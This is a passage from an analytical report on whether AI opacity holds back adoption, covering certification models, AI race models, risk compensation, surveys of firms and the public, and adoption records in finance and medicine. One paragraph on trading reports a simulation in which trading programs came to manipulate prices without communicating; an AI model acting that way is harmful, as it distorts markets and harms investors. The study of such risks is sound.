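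Buyers in this model know the certifier's rule and interpret it correctly, so they pay only the average value for certified products and don't trust them too much. Lizzeri's result therefore supports the complaint that certificates may reveal little, but not that they create unwarranted trust. For unwarranted trust to arise, buyers must also misjudge the certifier, like the buyers who took a 20 per cent audit for a 60 per cent one.

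The certifier also has a reason to reject products that would leave buyers worse off, because its fee comes out of what buyers are willing to pay, but it has no similar reason to look for harm to outsiders. It might therefore screen carefully for flaws that cost buyers money and ignore those that endanger the public.

The result depends on several assumptions. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. When sellers can improve their products, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) find in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* that a certifier gives them more reason to offer high quality, though less than if buyers could see quality for themselves. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) adds the possibility of bribery. If a certificate reveals nothing, producers have no reason to bribe the certifier, but they also have no reason to invest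 in quality.

The most doubtful assumption for AI is that sellers know the quality of what they sell. A developer may learn only from an audit whether its model has a hidden flaw. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, study a certifier whose tests give the seller new information. The seller pays for a test, sees the result and decides whether to publish it. Buyers can't distinguish a seller who never took the test from one who took it and hid a bad result.

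The certifier in this model earns the most by selling a precise test at a price that only some sellers will pay, so part of the market remains untested. A regulator who wanted buyers to know as much as possible would choose a less precise test, because it would sell for less, so more sellers would take it and publish the results. As a possible example, Asseyer and Weksler point out that only about half of US municipal bonds carry a detailed credit rating, whereas the much cruder Energy Star label covers 96 per cent of the US dishwasher market.

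If this holds for AI, a demanding audit that a few developers buy might tell the public less than a basic test that all of them take. But the argument rests on valuing information for its own sake. In the model, every product sells whether or not it is tested, so tests have no social benefit and their cost is wasted. Asseyer and Weksler attribute this result to the model's simplicity, and it wouldn't hold where a test could keep a dangerous product from being sold.

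### Safety and speed in a race

Buyers and regulators are absent from models of technology races, in which the pressure to deploy comes from a rival. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, consider two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each state starts with a capability $x$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance in the race is $k = x - s$. The chance that state 1 wins is

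$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}.$$

The number $m$ is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small performance lead raises a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if $m$ is 1 and 99 per cent if $m$ is 50.

Only the winner deploys the technology, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A state values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ measures the enmity between them. As $\eta$ rises, a state will give up more safety to keep its rival from winning.

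More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because reducing safety is then more likely to win the race. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by the enmity $\eta$, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of one third, so it wins but has a two-thirds chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 0.9, it chooses perfect safety.

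In the model, states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and abandon safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger except in highly decisive races, so transparency usually reduces the risk. They cite the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as an example of the second effect. The United States had given its own satellite programme low priority, but after the launch it rushed a satellite into orbit within four months.

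The relevant information is how capable a rival is, and developers publish much of it in system cards. Interpretability would instead affect the model's trade-off between safety and performance. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume this trade-off is fixed, with each unit of safety reducing performance by one unit. Tools that made AI systems easier to understand and correct might reduce that loss.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines what happens when a technology becomes safer. Two rivals choose whether to deploy the technology now or wait until they understand it better, and whether to use a cautious version or a more powerful, riskier one. A safety improvement makes each version less dangerous, but it also gives the rivals a reason to deploy a version they would previously have avoided, so total risk can rise. Once the technology is safe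 enough, further improvements always reduce the risk.

Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of a related model, gives a more cautious account. Competition can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, because companies use the breakthrough to build more powerful systems at the same risk as before. But total risk can rise only if the improvement works equally well for systems at every level of power and the rule that decides who wins takes a particular form. The group considers these conditions "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

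The same work suggests that safety research may help most where developers are careless. A company that already pushes performance as far as it can cannot respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, so the improvement makes its systems safer. A company that had been limiting performance for safety's sake may use a small improvement as a reason to go further. Similarly, in the worked example, even a weak audit helps when buyers would otherwise have deployed everything, but it can do harm when they had been holding back from deployment.

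Models of this kind assume that people calculate, which real competitors may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put human players in a short race. Players who fell behind made less safe choices, although this finding came from exploratory analysis, not a preplanned test. The experiment varied the risk to the players themselves and left out harm to everyone else.

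### Do people take more risk when they feel safer?

The idea that safety measures encourage risk-taking predates the debate about AI. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman. In the 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded dashboards and other safety features. Peltzman (1975) argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that drivers responded by taking more risks. He recalls in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that his research assistant compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and found no benefit.

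Peltzman concluded that seat belts saved lives inside cars, but that additional deaths among people outside them, such as pedestrians, cancelled out the gain. This resembles the case in which an accurate audit benefits buyers and harms society. The driver has good reason to feel safer, but the faster driving harms other people.

Other researchers disputed how much drivers offset safety devices by taking more risks. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) noted that several studies had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the devices' protection appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found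 little or no sign of offsetting. A later review in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* reports that most tests had found some offsetting. But those tests used population totals, which make it hard to tell whether the drivers with safer cars were the ones taking more risks.

Studies of face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic were just as divided. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used mobile phone location data and differences in when US states and counties introduced mask orders. People under the orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home on average and went to restaurants more, though the researchers couldn't tell whether this increased transmission overall. A Dutch study, *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, reported the opposite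 result. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that this offset at most part of the reduction in risk.

*People interact closer* also distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis. Risk compensation means that one protective step leads people to drop another. Risk homeostasis is the stronger claim that people have a preferred level of risk and keep returning to it. If homeostasis were true, no safety measure could help for long unless it changed how much risk people wanted. The evidence on cars and masks gives little support to homeostasis. When people do compensate, they usually seem to lose only part of the protection.

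If interpretability makes models safer and people respond by giving them somewhat riskier work, experience with cars suggests that some of the safety gain will survive. But the seat belt record is a better guide to AI that people already use than to AI they are still holding back. The people in these studies were already driving or going out, though seat belts may have changed how fast they drove. An audit that removes a binding barrier can take deployment from zero to 94 models at once. In the worked example, the 60 per cent audit more than halves the chance that any one deployed model is flawed, yet the number of flawed models in use still rises.

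## Surveys: what firms and the public say holds them back

In the worked example, the effect of an audit depended on whether buyers would have deployed the models without one. The obvious way to find out is to ask them, and since 2024 pollsters have often asked companies what worries them about AI and what keeps them from using more of it. Many of the answers mention explainability, a system's ability to give understandable reasons for its outputs. It is rarely the most common answer, and the most dramatic figures come from companies that sell explainable products.

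Ideally, pollsters would ask a company whether it would deploy a particular system if someone explained how it worked and nothing else changed. A yes would show that opacity was the obstacle. Pollsters usually ask easier questions, such as which risks people see or what they would do in a hypothetical case, and only occasionally ask what a company has done.

### How a risk became a barrier

In a 2024 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40 per cent of respondents named explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17 per cent said they were working to reduce that risk. *Building AI trust*, the McKinsey article that reports these figures, urges companies to invest in explainability. If a lack of explainability had been keeping the 40 per cent from something they badly wanted, more of them would probably have been working on it. But the low figure doesn't prove that companies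 don't care, because those that rent a model from a developer may have no way to make it more explainable.

Two years later, the figure reappeared in a stronger form. *Why transparent AI matters for enterprise trust* (Hall, 2026), an opinion piece on the technology site TechRadar by an executive at the data company Snowflake, treated it as evidence that poor explainability blocks trust in AI. On the same day, WireByte, which produces its articles with AI assistance, published *Global AI Adoption Halted by Lack of Transparency* (2026). It reported that 40 per cent of organisations worldwide "are prevented from fully adopting AI technology" because they can't see how it works, and credited McKinsey with the finding. The article's picture came from the server that hosts TechRadar's images, so the article was probably based on Hall's piece.

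WireByte misreported McKinsey's survey. The respondents were talking about generative AI in 2024, but WireByte presented their answers as a fact about all AI in 2026. It also turned a share of respondents into a share of the world's organisations. Its worst error was to present a risk as a prohibition, since a firm can name a key risk of using AI and still use it.

McKinsey has since asked about barriers directly in *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment. Nearly two-thirds named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to fully using AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. Far fewer named regulatory uncertainty or technical limitations. Among particular risks, 74 per cent rated inaccuracy as highly relevant and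 72 per cent rated cybersecurity that way.

"Security and risk concerns" could include unease about opaque models, so this result doesn't rule out opacity as a barrier. But the top risks were that an agent would make mistakes or let an attacker in. Interpretability could reduce both risks by making agents more reliable, but an explanation alone seems less likely to reassure a company that fears being hacked.

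Respondents to other McKinsey surveys reported more ordinary obstacles. *Building the AI-powered organization* draws on 10,018 responses from mid-2025. In each of Europe, North America and Asia-Pacific, about four in ten respondents named organisational problems such as managing change, and about three in ten named inadequate technology, including old computer systems. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked 1,719 people in May and June 2026 whether running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and one in five said yes. This question is about something the organisation did, so the answers are better evidence of a real constraint than any ranking of risks.

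### Polls from companies that sell explanations

The survey result that most helps the critics comes from Dataiku, which sells software for building and governing AI. In 2025 it hired the Harris Poll to survey more than 800 senior data executives in eight countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan. According to Virtualization Review's *Execs Fear Ousting Due to Failed AI Projects*, 52 per cent said they had delayed or blocked the deployment of AI agents because of concerns about explainability. Dataiku's chief executive concluded, in line with the company's interests, that most failed AI projects have problems that "more explainability, traceability, and governance" can overcome.

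The figure could be accurate despite the commercial interest behind it, and it helps that the question was about past conduct. If half of these executives did hold back agents for this reason, opacity slows at least some deployments. But the figure doesn't distinguish a two-week delay from a permanent ban, or an executive who stopped one agent out of fifty from one who stopped them all. It also doesn't show why the delays ended. The company may have obtained a better explanation, assigned a person to check the agent's work, or decided not to wait any longer.

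The same poll suggests that most companies approve at least some AI agents without an explanation, since only 19 per cent of the executives said they always require agents to "show their work" first. The companies were also using systems they distrusted. Eighty per cent of the executives considered an accurate but unexplained decision more dangerous than a wrong but traceable one, and 59 per cent said that AI errors had already caused business problems in the past year.

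*As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency* (Davison, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 2,000 senior finance decision-makers, which Sage, a seller of accounting software, commissioned from the research firm IDC. Of those surveyed, 71 per cent said they would reject an AI tool that was 99 per cent accurate if it could not explain its answers. More than half of the organisations would pay extra for AI that showed more clearly how it reached its decisions.

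The 71 per cent is a prediction about an imaginary product, and its meaning depends largely on what respondents imagined as the alternative. A firm that refuses the tool loses no accuracy if another tool is just as accurate and gives reasons, but it loses a great deal if the only alternative is a clerk who is right 95 per cent of the time. The question as reported doesn't specify the alternative, so the result can't show how much accuracy finance leaders would give up for an explanation.

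The same white paper has better evidence of what finance professionals do now. They spend nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, checking and defending AI outputs, and almost one in five spend 30 hours or more. They wouldn't have this work if they refused to use unexplained AI, so opacity seems to add to their workload more than it stops them from using AI. A tool that cut those hours would be worth paying for, and might lead a finance department that already uses AI to use it more.

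Sage contrasts "black box" systems with "glass box" ones that show the reasoning, sources and logic behind a recommendation. An accountant who wants to know which invoices went into a total needs a record of the sources, which a software company can provide without examining the model's activations. So even if demand for explanations is as strong as Sage reports, much of it may be for products that have little to do with mechanistic interpretability.

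### Banks, insurers and their supervisors

Finance is a good place to look for barriers to AI deployment, because supervisors can demand reasons for important decisions and Amodei used mortgages as his example. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks, rated how much each factor on a list constrained their use of AI.

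| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small | Any constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient talent or skills | 25% | 32% | 24% | 81% |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% | 62% |
| Safety, security and robustness of models | 19% | 32% | 30% | 81% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% | 79% |
| Resilience and cybersecurity rules | 12% | 22% | 17% | 51% |
| The FCA's Consumer Duty and conduct rules | 5% | 21% | 23% | 49% |

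Seventy-nine per cent of firms find explainability a constraint, but only 16 per cent find it a large one. The Bank of England ranks it third among non-regulatory constraints, behind safety and skills. If large and medium constraints are counted together, it moves ahead of safety, with 54 per cent against 51. Explainability is therefore a serious concern for these firms, but a shortage of skilled people is a bigger one on either count.

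Three-quarters of the firms were already using AI. Among those using it or planning to, 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34 per cent said they understood them completely. Understanding was incomplete mainly because firms understood models from outside suppliers less well than their own.

The survey gives little evidence that firms keep third-party models, which they may understand less well than their own, away from important work. Firms rated 16 per cent of their third-party uses as highly important to the business, the same share as for all uses. They were somewhat more cautious with foundation models, the large general-purpose kind that includes chatbots, where the share was 12 per cent. Only 2 per cent of all uses involved fully autonomous decisions, so firms may be relying on human supervision where they would otherwise need an explanation.

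About 81 per cent of the firms using AI already used at least one explainability method, usually a ranking of the most important inputs or Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Both are post-hoc methods, like LIME. Firms still described explainability as a constraint, perhaps because these methods suit credit models better than chatbots.

Chatbots and agents have spread a good deal since 2024, so these answers are becoming outdated. The Bank and the FCA ran a new voluntary edition of the survey in July 2026, and Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, expected the results by the end of the year.

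*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, is more recent and broader, covering 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell them AI, and 130 central banks and other regulators. Its summary lists lack of explainability among the prominent risks, but the figure it gives is for regulators, 56 per cent of whom named it, compared with 43 per cent of vendors and 37 per cent of financial firms. Across all three groups, it ranked ninth of the twelve leading risks, at 42 per cent. Data privacy came first at 73 per cent, followed by unreliable outputs at 69 per cent.

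The gap of 19 percentage points between firms and regulators was the widest for any risk that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance compared. The Centre's explanation is that regulators need reasons to judge whether a decision was fair and to hold someone accountable, whereas a firm may be content with a model whose outputs are accurate. In the survey, 79 per cent of regulators called explainability important or critical to their objectives. If opacity does stop deployments in finance, the reason is probably less the firms' own reluctance than what they expect supervisors to demand.

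When the Cambridge researchers asked firms about obstacles to adopting AI, the answers differed from the list of risks. Firms most often cited talent (41 per cent), followed by the availability and quality of data (40 per cent). The rest of the top six were money, technology, the difficulty of measuring returns, and the regulatory and legal environment. Explainability was not among them. Vendors described similar problems at their clients, with 72 per cent citing poor or incomplete data and 46 per cent citing old systems that keep data in separate places, neither of which would be fixed by better explanations of a model.

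Half of the financial firms said they used explainability methods, and the rest did not or were unsure. Since 81 per cent were adopting AI at some level, at least about three in ten firms must have been adopting it without explanations, or without knowing whether they had any. Some of these firms may use models simple enough not to need explainability methods. But a firm that required explanations before adopting AI would surely know whether it had them.

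The best evidence of a barrier in this report comes from workshops rather than the survey. Through Project Noor, the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, is developing tools that supervisors could use to examine banks' AI models. Banks and supervisors at the project's workshops described a notably low appetite for using generative AI or agents where the stakes are high. They said banks were cautious partly because some supervisors had not issued detailed guidance. Supervisors could remove that obstacle by publishing guidance, even if nobody learned anything new about the models. But if they required explanations that no one can yet provide, the models' opacity would become the obstacle instead.

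### Businesses that see no use for AI

Unlike surveys limited to companies already interested in AI, the US Census Bureau's regular business survey also covers those that never considered it. The bureau added a set of questions on AI from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 of the roughly 1.2 million businesses sampled responded. The response rate of nearly 10 per cent could bias the results, but the survey is far larger than any vendor's poll, and the bureau has no commercial interest in the findings.

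Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* covers one state, whose results closely track the national ones overall. Among businesses there with no plans to use AI in the next six months, about 63 per cent said the technology did not apply to them. Roughly 22 per cent cited a lack of knowledge about AI, and roughly 22 per cent cited concerns about privacy or security. Only 7 per cent cited cost, and about 6 per cent cited a lack of skilled workers. Respondents could choose more than one reason.

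Interpretability research will not persuade a business to adopt AI if it sees no use for it. Nor is it likely to help the 22 per cent who lack knowledge, because a roofing company that doesn't know what AI could do for it needs a demonstration rather than a list of a model's internal features. Of the reasons that Smith reports, only privacy and security are clearly concerns that assurance could ease, and an audit of how a supplier stores data would probably reassure these businesses more than research on the model's internals.

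The survey is less informative about the uses that most concern the critics. It counts a café the same as a national bank, and most businesses are small. Among the largest firms, adoption is higher and the remaining decisions are harder, such as whether to let an agent approve payments. One such decision can affect more people than a thousand cafés do, but it barely changes the overall percentage of businesses.

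### What a list does to the answers

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Google survey analysis* (2024) found that 55 per cent of small business owners and executives picked the cost of AI tools as a barrier to using more AI, more than picked any other option offered. But those who weren't using AI said instead that they didn't need it, didn't understand it, valued human work, or thought it didn't apply to their business.

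Part of the gap between 55 per cent in that survey and 7 per cent in North Carolina is real, since the surveys are two years apart and questioned different groups. But they also asked different questions. An owner who has never wanted AI can truthfully agree that its price is a barrier to using more of it but, if asked why the business doesn't use AI, would say the business has no use for it.

A ready-made list tends to inflate concerns because recognising a worry is easier than thinking of one. An executive who would never have mentioned explainability unprompted may tick it when it appears on a list, and where respondents can tick several boxes, they don't have to choose between worries. Respondents may also overstate their concern, because people responsible for AI governance don't want to appear relaxed about opaque systems. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Monitoring AI Adoption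 in the US Economy* lists question framing and this wish to give respectable answers among the possible reasons why surveys of AI adoption disagree, but identifies differences in who was sampled as probably the most important.

In the Cambridge survey, 342 financial firms selected an average of 5.6 of the twelve leading risks each (1,925 selections in total). Most of these firms were using AI anyway, so the risks a firm selected were not necessarily enough to stop it from deploying AI.

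Even a worry that really does stop a deployment may not be the only obstacle. A bank may truthfully report that opacity, messy records and a shortage of staff all hold it back. Explaining the model would then speed up deployment only once the bank had dealt with the other two problems.

A fixed list of answers can also understate a concern, because one left off the list gets few votes or none. An owner who distrusts software whose decisions can't be explained might tick privacy and security because no other option is closer, or answer that AI doesn't apply to the business. So although the census results make it unlikely that opacity keeps most American businesses from using AI, they can't show what share it does keep away.

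### What the public says it wants

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in total. Members of the public valued interpretability across a wide range of uses, and considered it more important when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something scarce. But when they had to choose between an interpretable system and a more accurate one, they put accuracy first, especially in those same cases.

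This result fits badly with Sage's 71 per cent. The finance leaders considered an unexplained tool on its own, while the participants in these studies faced a trade-off. Unlike patients or travellers, finance leaders also have a professional reason to want explanations, because they have to defend their figures to auditors. If Nussberger and colleagues are right about the public's preferences, opacity is a weak barrier where one would most expect a strong one, as long as people believe the opaque system is better.

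Workers who avoid AI give different reasons. *Why your employees aren’t using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which nearly half of the workers not using AI had ethical objections to it or concerns about data privacy and security. Others feared that AI would replace them, or felt unprepared to use it. Learning how AI works gives someone who objects to it on principle no reason to change their mind, and proof that a system is reliable may worry a worker who fears replacement even more.

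The critics' charge also covers audits and certificates, which seem more likely than explanations to persuade the public. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Most respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance measures were in place, such as reliability monitoring, human control and independent verification. KPMG sells assurance, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, as Dataiku had in its own.

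The question is also easy to agree with, since there is little reason for independent checks to make anyone trust a system less. And more trust need not mean more use. In the study, 46 per cent of people were willing to trust AI but 66 per cent said they used it regularly, so at least a fifth used it regularly without being willing to trust it. An audit might make these people more comfortable with AI and lead some of them to use it for more important tasks, but it could not increase the number of users, since they already use it.

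## Adoption records: what people use without explanations

American finance firms are among the heaviest users of AI, even though finance is closely supervised. If opacity kept AI out of use in general, the effect should be clear in such a field. Adoption records help check what executives tell pollsters about barriers to using AI.

### Which firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied, a consultant, compiled the results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which shows the share rising from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. The share was 25.0 per cent in the two weeks to 1 November, but the question had changed by then. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super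 Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

Willison also charted use by firm size. These figures average the six surveys up to 4 October 2026, so they lag slightly behind a rising trend.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

Large firms use AI the most, even though they have more lawyers and compliance staff who could object to an unexplained system. But they also have more departments where someone might use it, so the pattern doesn't show that they worry less about opacity.

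Differences between sectors are just as wide. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 33.9 per cent of finance and insurance firms were using AI in the survey that closed on 3 May 2026, compared with 19.8 per cent of all firms and about 14 per cent of retailers. Of the sectors the bureau listed, only information had a higher rate, at 39.7 per cent. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50 to 60 per cent among very large firms in finance, information and professional services around the end of 2025.

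Other measures give higher totals because they cover different firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) cites payment records from the company Ramp, in which 55.9 per cent of US businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a similar figure for "all businesses", but it appears to come from the same records. Ramp's customers may not be typical.

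Most British financial firms that used AI in 2024 already had some explainability method, and Amodei could argue that such methods are why finance adopted AI so widely. That is plausible for credit scoring, but much less so for chatbots and other generative AI, because nobody can fully explain how those models produce their answers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* reports that 63 per cent of American finance workers were using generative AI at work by November 2025.

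### Are the uses low-stakes?

Banks might use AI heavily only where nobody needs an explanation, such as drafting emails. The census data partly support this. Bonney and colleagues found that, among American firms using AI, 52 per cent use it in sales and marketing, 45 per cent in strategy and business development, and 41 per cent in IT. Two-thirds use it only to help with tasks, not to take them over. Where workers use generative AI, writing or editing is by far the most common task, at 85 per cent.

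In finance, too, four of the five most common uses are in the back office, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. But back-office mistakes can be serious. A bug in payment software can harm more customers than a badly worded letter, and three-quarters of the firms in the Cambridge survey were at least piloting AI in software engineering, including 42 per cent that had fully deployed it there. The survey also found 57 per cent of firms at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54 per cent for credit risk modelling, where a mistake could leave a customer without an account or a loan. Those two figures don't separate language models from the statistical models that lenders have used for years.

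A better test is how much the firms let AI decide. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, 55 per cent of AI uses in the 2024 survey of British finance involved some automated decision-making, and 24 per cent of those were semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous uses therefore made up about 13 per cent of all uses.

The Bank of England and the FCA published the next edition of their survey in October 2026. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that AI adoption had reached 86 per cent. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article based on *Financial Times* reporting, says 80 per cent of the firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms completed the whole survey, so 2 per cent is roughly two firms.

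CIO Dive reports that another survey, by the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, found that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 per cent of those gave the agents autonomy. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both can be true if most firms allow their agents some autonomy and very few allow them a lot. For example, a firm might let an agent sort customer complaints by itself but not approve a mortgage. Firms may soon allow more, since the FCA's *The Mills Review* describes a move from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

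The low-stakes reply is partly right. Financial firms use AI in important work, but they usually keep a person in charge of the decision. That person may not be much of a safeguard if they approve outputs without understanding them.

In the 2026 British survey, firms had bought 53 per cent of the AI systems they considered most important from outside suppliers. 凤凰网 reports that only 24 per cent said they understood these systems in depth, while 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. This fits part of the critics' charge, because assurance is evidently helping firms to use systems they don't understand. But nothing in these figures suggests that the assurances came from interpretability research, and a supplier can instead reassure a bank with security certificates, test results or a contract.

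### Chatbots at home

Consumers don't have to justify using AI to a compliance department or a supervisor. By November 2025, about half of the US population was using generative AI outside work, up 10.4 percentage points in a year, according to the Real-Time Population Survey, a household survey that *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* draws on. These people used it even though developers could not fully explain its answers.

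People can judge a chatbot by trying it when its mistakes are easy to spot. If it suggests a recipe or fixes a spreadsheet formula, the user soon finds out whether the answer works, and an explanation of the model's internals would add little. Trying it isn't enough when a wrong answer looks just like a right one, as with a fluent summary of a document the user hasn't read. Mass use shows that people will use chatbots without explanations, but it isn't evidence that doing so is wise.

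### Medicine

Doctors also rely on drugs that nobody fully understands. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, says that about 4,900 drugs are in routine use and that "we don't fully know how most of them really work". Doctors prescribe them because trials have shown they help. Shah thinks careful testing can be enough for AI models too.

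The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a broadly similar approach to medical devices. By July 2025 its public list of authorised devices that use AI had more than 1,200 entries, most of them for reading medical images. The agency mainly wants evidence that a device is safe and effective for its stated purpose, or substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It encourages manufacturers to tell users how a device performs and where it falls short, but it doesn't require them to trace how a neural network reaches each result, so these devices could be authorised without mechanistic interpretability.

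The FDA's list of authorised devices shows which ones manufacturers may sell, but not how often doctors use them. A hospital might pass over an authorised device because its doctors distrust black boxes, or because no insurer will pay for its use.

In early October 2026, 27.6 per cent of American businesses in health care and social assistance were using AI, three points above the national rate, according to Kent Applied. Nursing and residential homes were about half as likely to use it as doctors' offices and other outpatient services. These figures cover scheduling and paperwork as well as diagnosis, so they don't show how often AI influences treatment.

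Explanations can also make doctors less willing to use a good model. Shah describes a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. The prediction was accurate, but a clinician who wanted a medical cause might have dismissed it and failed to call the patient's family in time. A doctor who knew only that nine of the last ten such warnings had been right would have called the family.

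### Where firms hold capable models back

Trading is the clearest case of firms withholding a decision from AI. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, and that fewer than one in ten of the British firms expected agents to execute trades within the next year. These firms can afford the best models and have many staff who understand them, so cost and lack of skill are unlikely to be the main reasons.

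Regulators have named reasons other than opacity, though opacity could be one too. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee fears agents at different institutions will respond to similar information in the same way and make markets more volatile. In a simulation by researchers at the Wharton business school, trading programs that never communicated still came to manipulate prices as they reacted to one another. Explaining each program would not remove this danger, because ten banks could each understand their own agent perfectly and all ten agents could still sell at the same moment.

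Opacity is more likely to affect adoption in lending, because a refused applicant may be owed a reason. Shah is comfortable with unexplained models in medicine but thinks the law should require a causal explanation when an automated system denies someone a loan. British regulators still treat credit assessment as unsettled. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that their AI Consortium, a forum of public bodies and private firms, is studying AI in credit and trading as "edge cases".

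Even if lenders never let a language model decide loans alone, opacity may not be the reason. The model may give different answers to nearly identical applications. Lenders may fear being sued over its mistakes. Or they may already have a cheap scoring model that predicts repayment well enough that a more expensive one would add little. To separate these causes, researchers would need cases in which only one of them changed.

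| Suspected cause | Change that would test it |
|---|---|
| Opacity | Lenders get faithful explanations of each decision, with no gain in accuracy |
| Unreliability | The model makes fewer errors but remains just as hard to explain |
| Liability | A supplier or insurer agrees to cover losses from the same model |
| Cost | The same model becomes cheaper to run and check |

A comparison group would matter too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers give explanations to 100 lenders chosen at random and none to another 100. At the start, 5 lenders in each group let the model decide small loans on its own. A year later, 17 in the first group and 14 in the second do. The second group gained 9 deployments without explanations, so explanations probably account for only about 3 of the first group's 12 new deployments. Without the second group, researchers could mistakenly credit explanations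 with all 12.

Real explanations would make the experiment's results harder to interpret, because they tend to change several things at once. A lender may use them to find and fix errors, which makes the model more reliable, or to defend a decision in court, which reduces the lender's liability. Researchers could partly separate these effects by giving some lenders explanations while keeping the model unchanged, and others the improved model without explanations.

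Adoption records don't compare AI use with and without explanations. They show that opacity does not stop adoption in general, but not how much more people would use AI if it were explained. About 25 per cent of American firms use AI today, and that figure is consistent with explanations raising the share to 26 per cent or to 50. The firms that already use AI may also have tasks that suit an unexplained model, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how other firms would respond.

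Existing users could also use AI much more. Executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues averaged only 1.5 hours of AI use a week. TechInformed cites an estimate by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that 43 per cent of American workers used AI on the job in early 2026, but for only 5.2 per cent of all working hours. If explanations do speed deployment, the effect may appear more in how many decisions firms let AI make alone than in how many firms use it.

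## Laws and supervisory rules that require explanations

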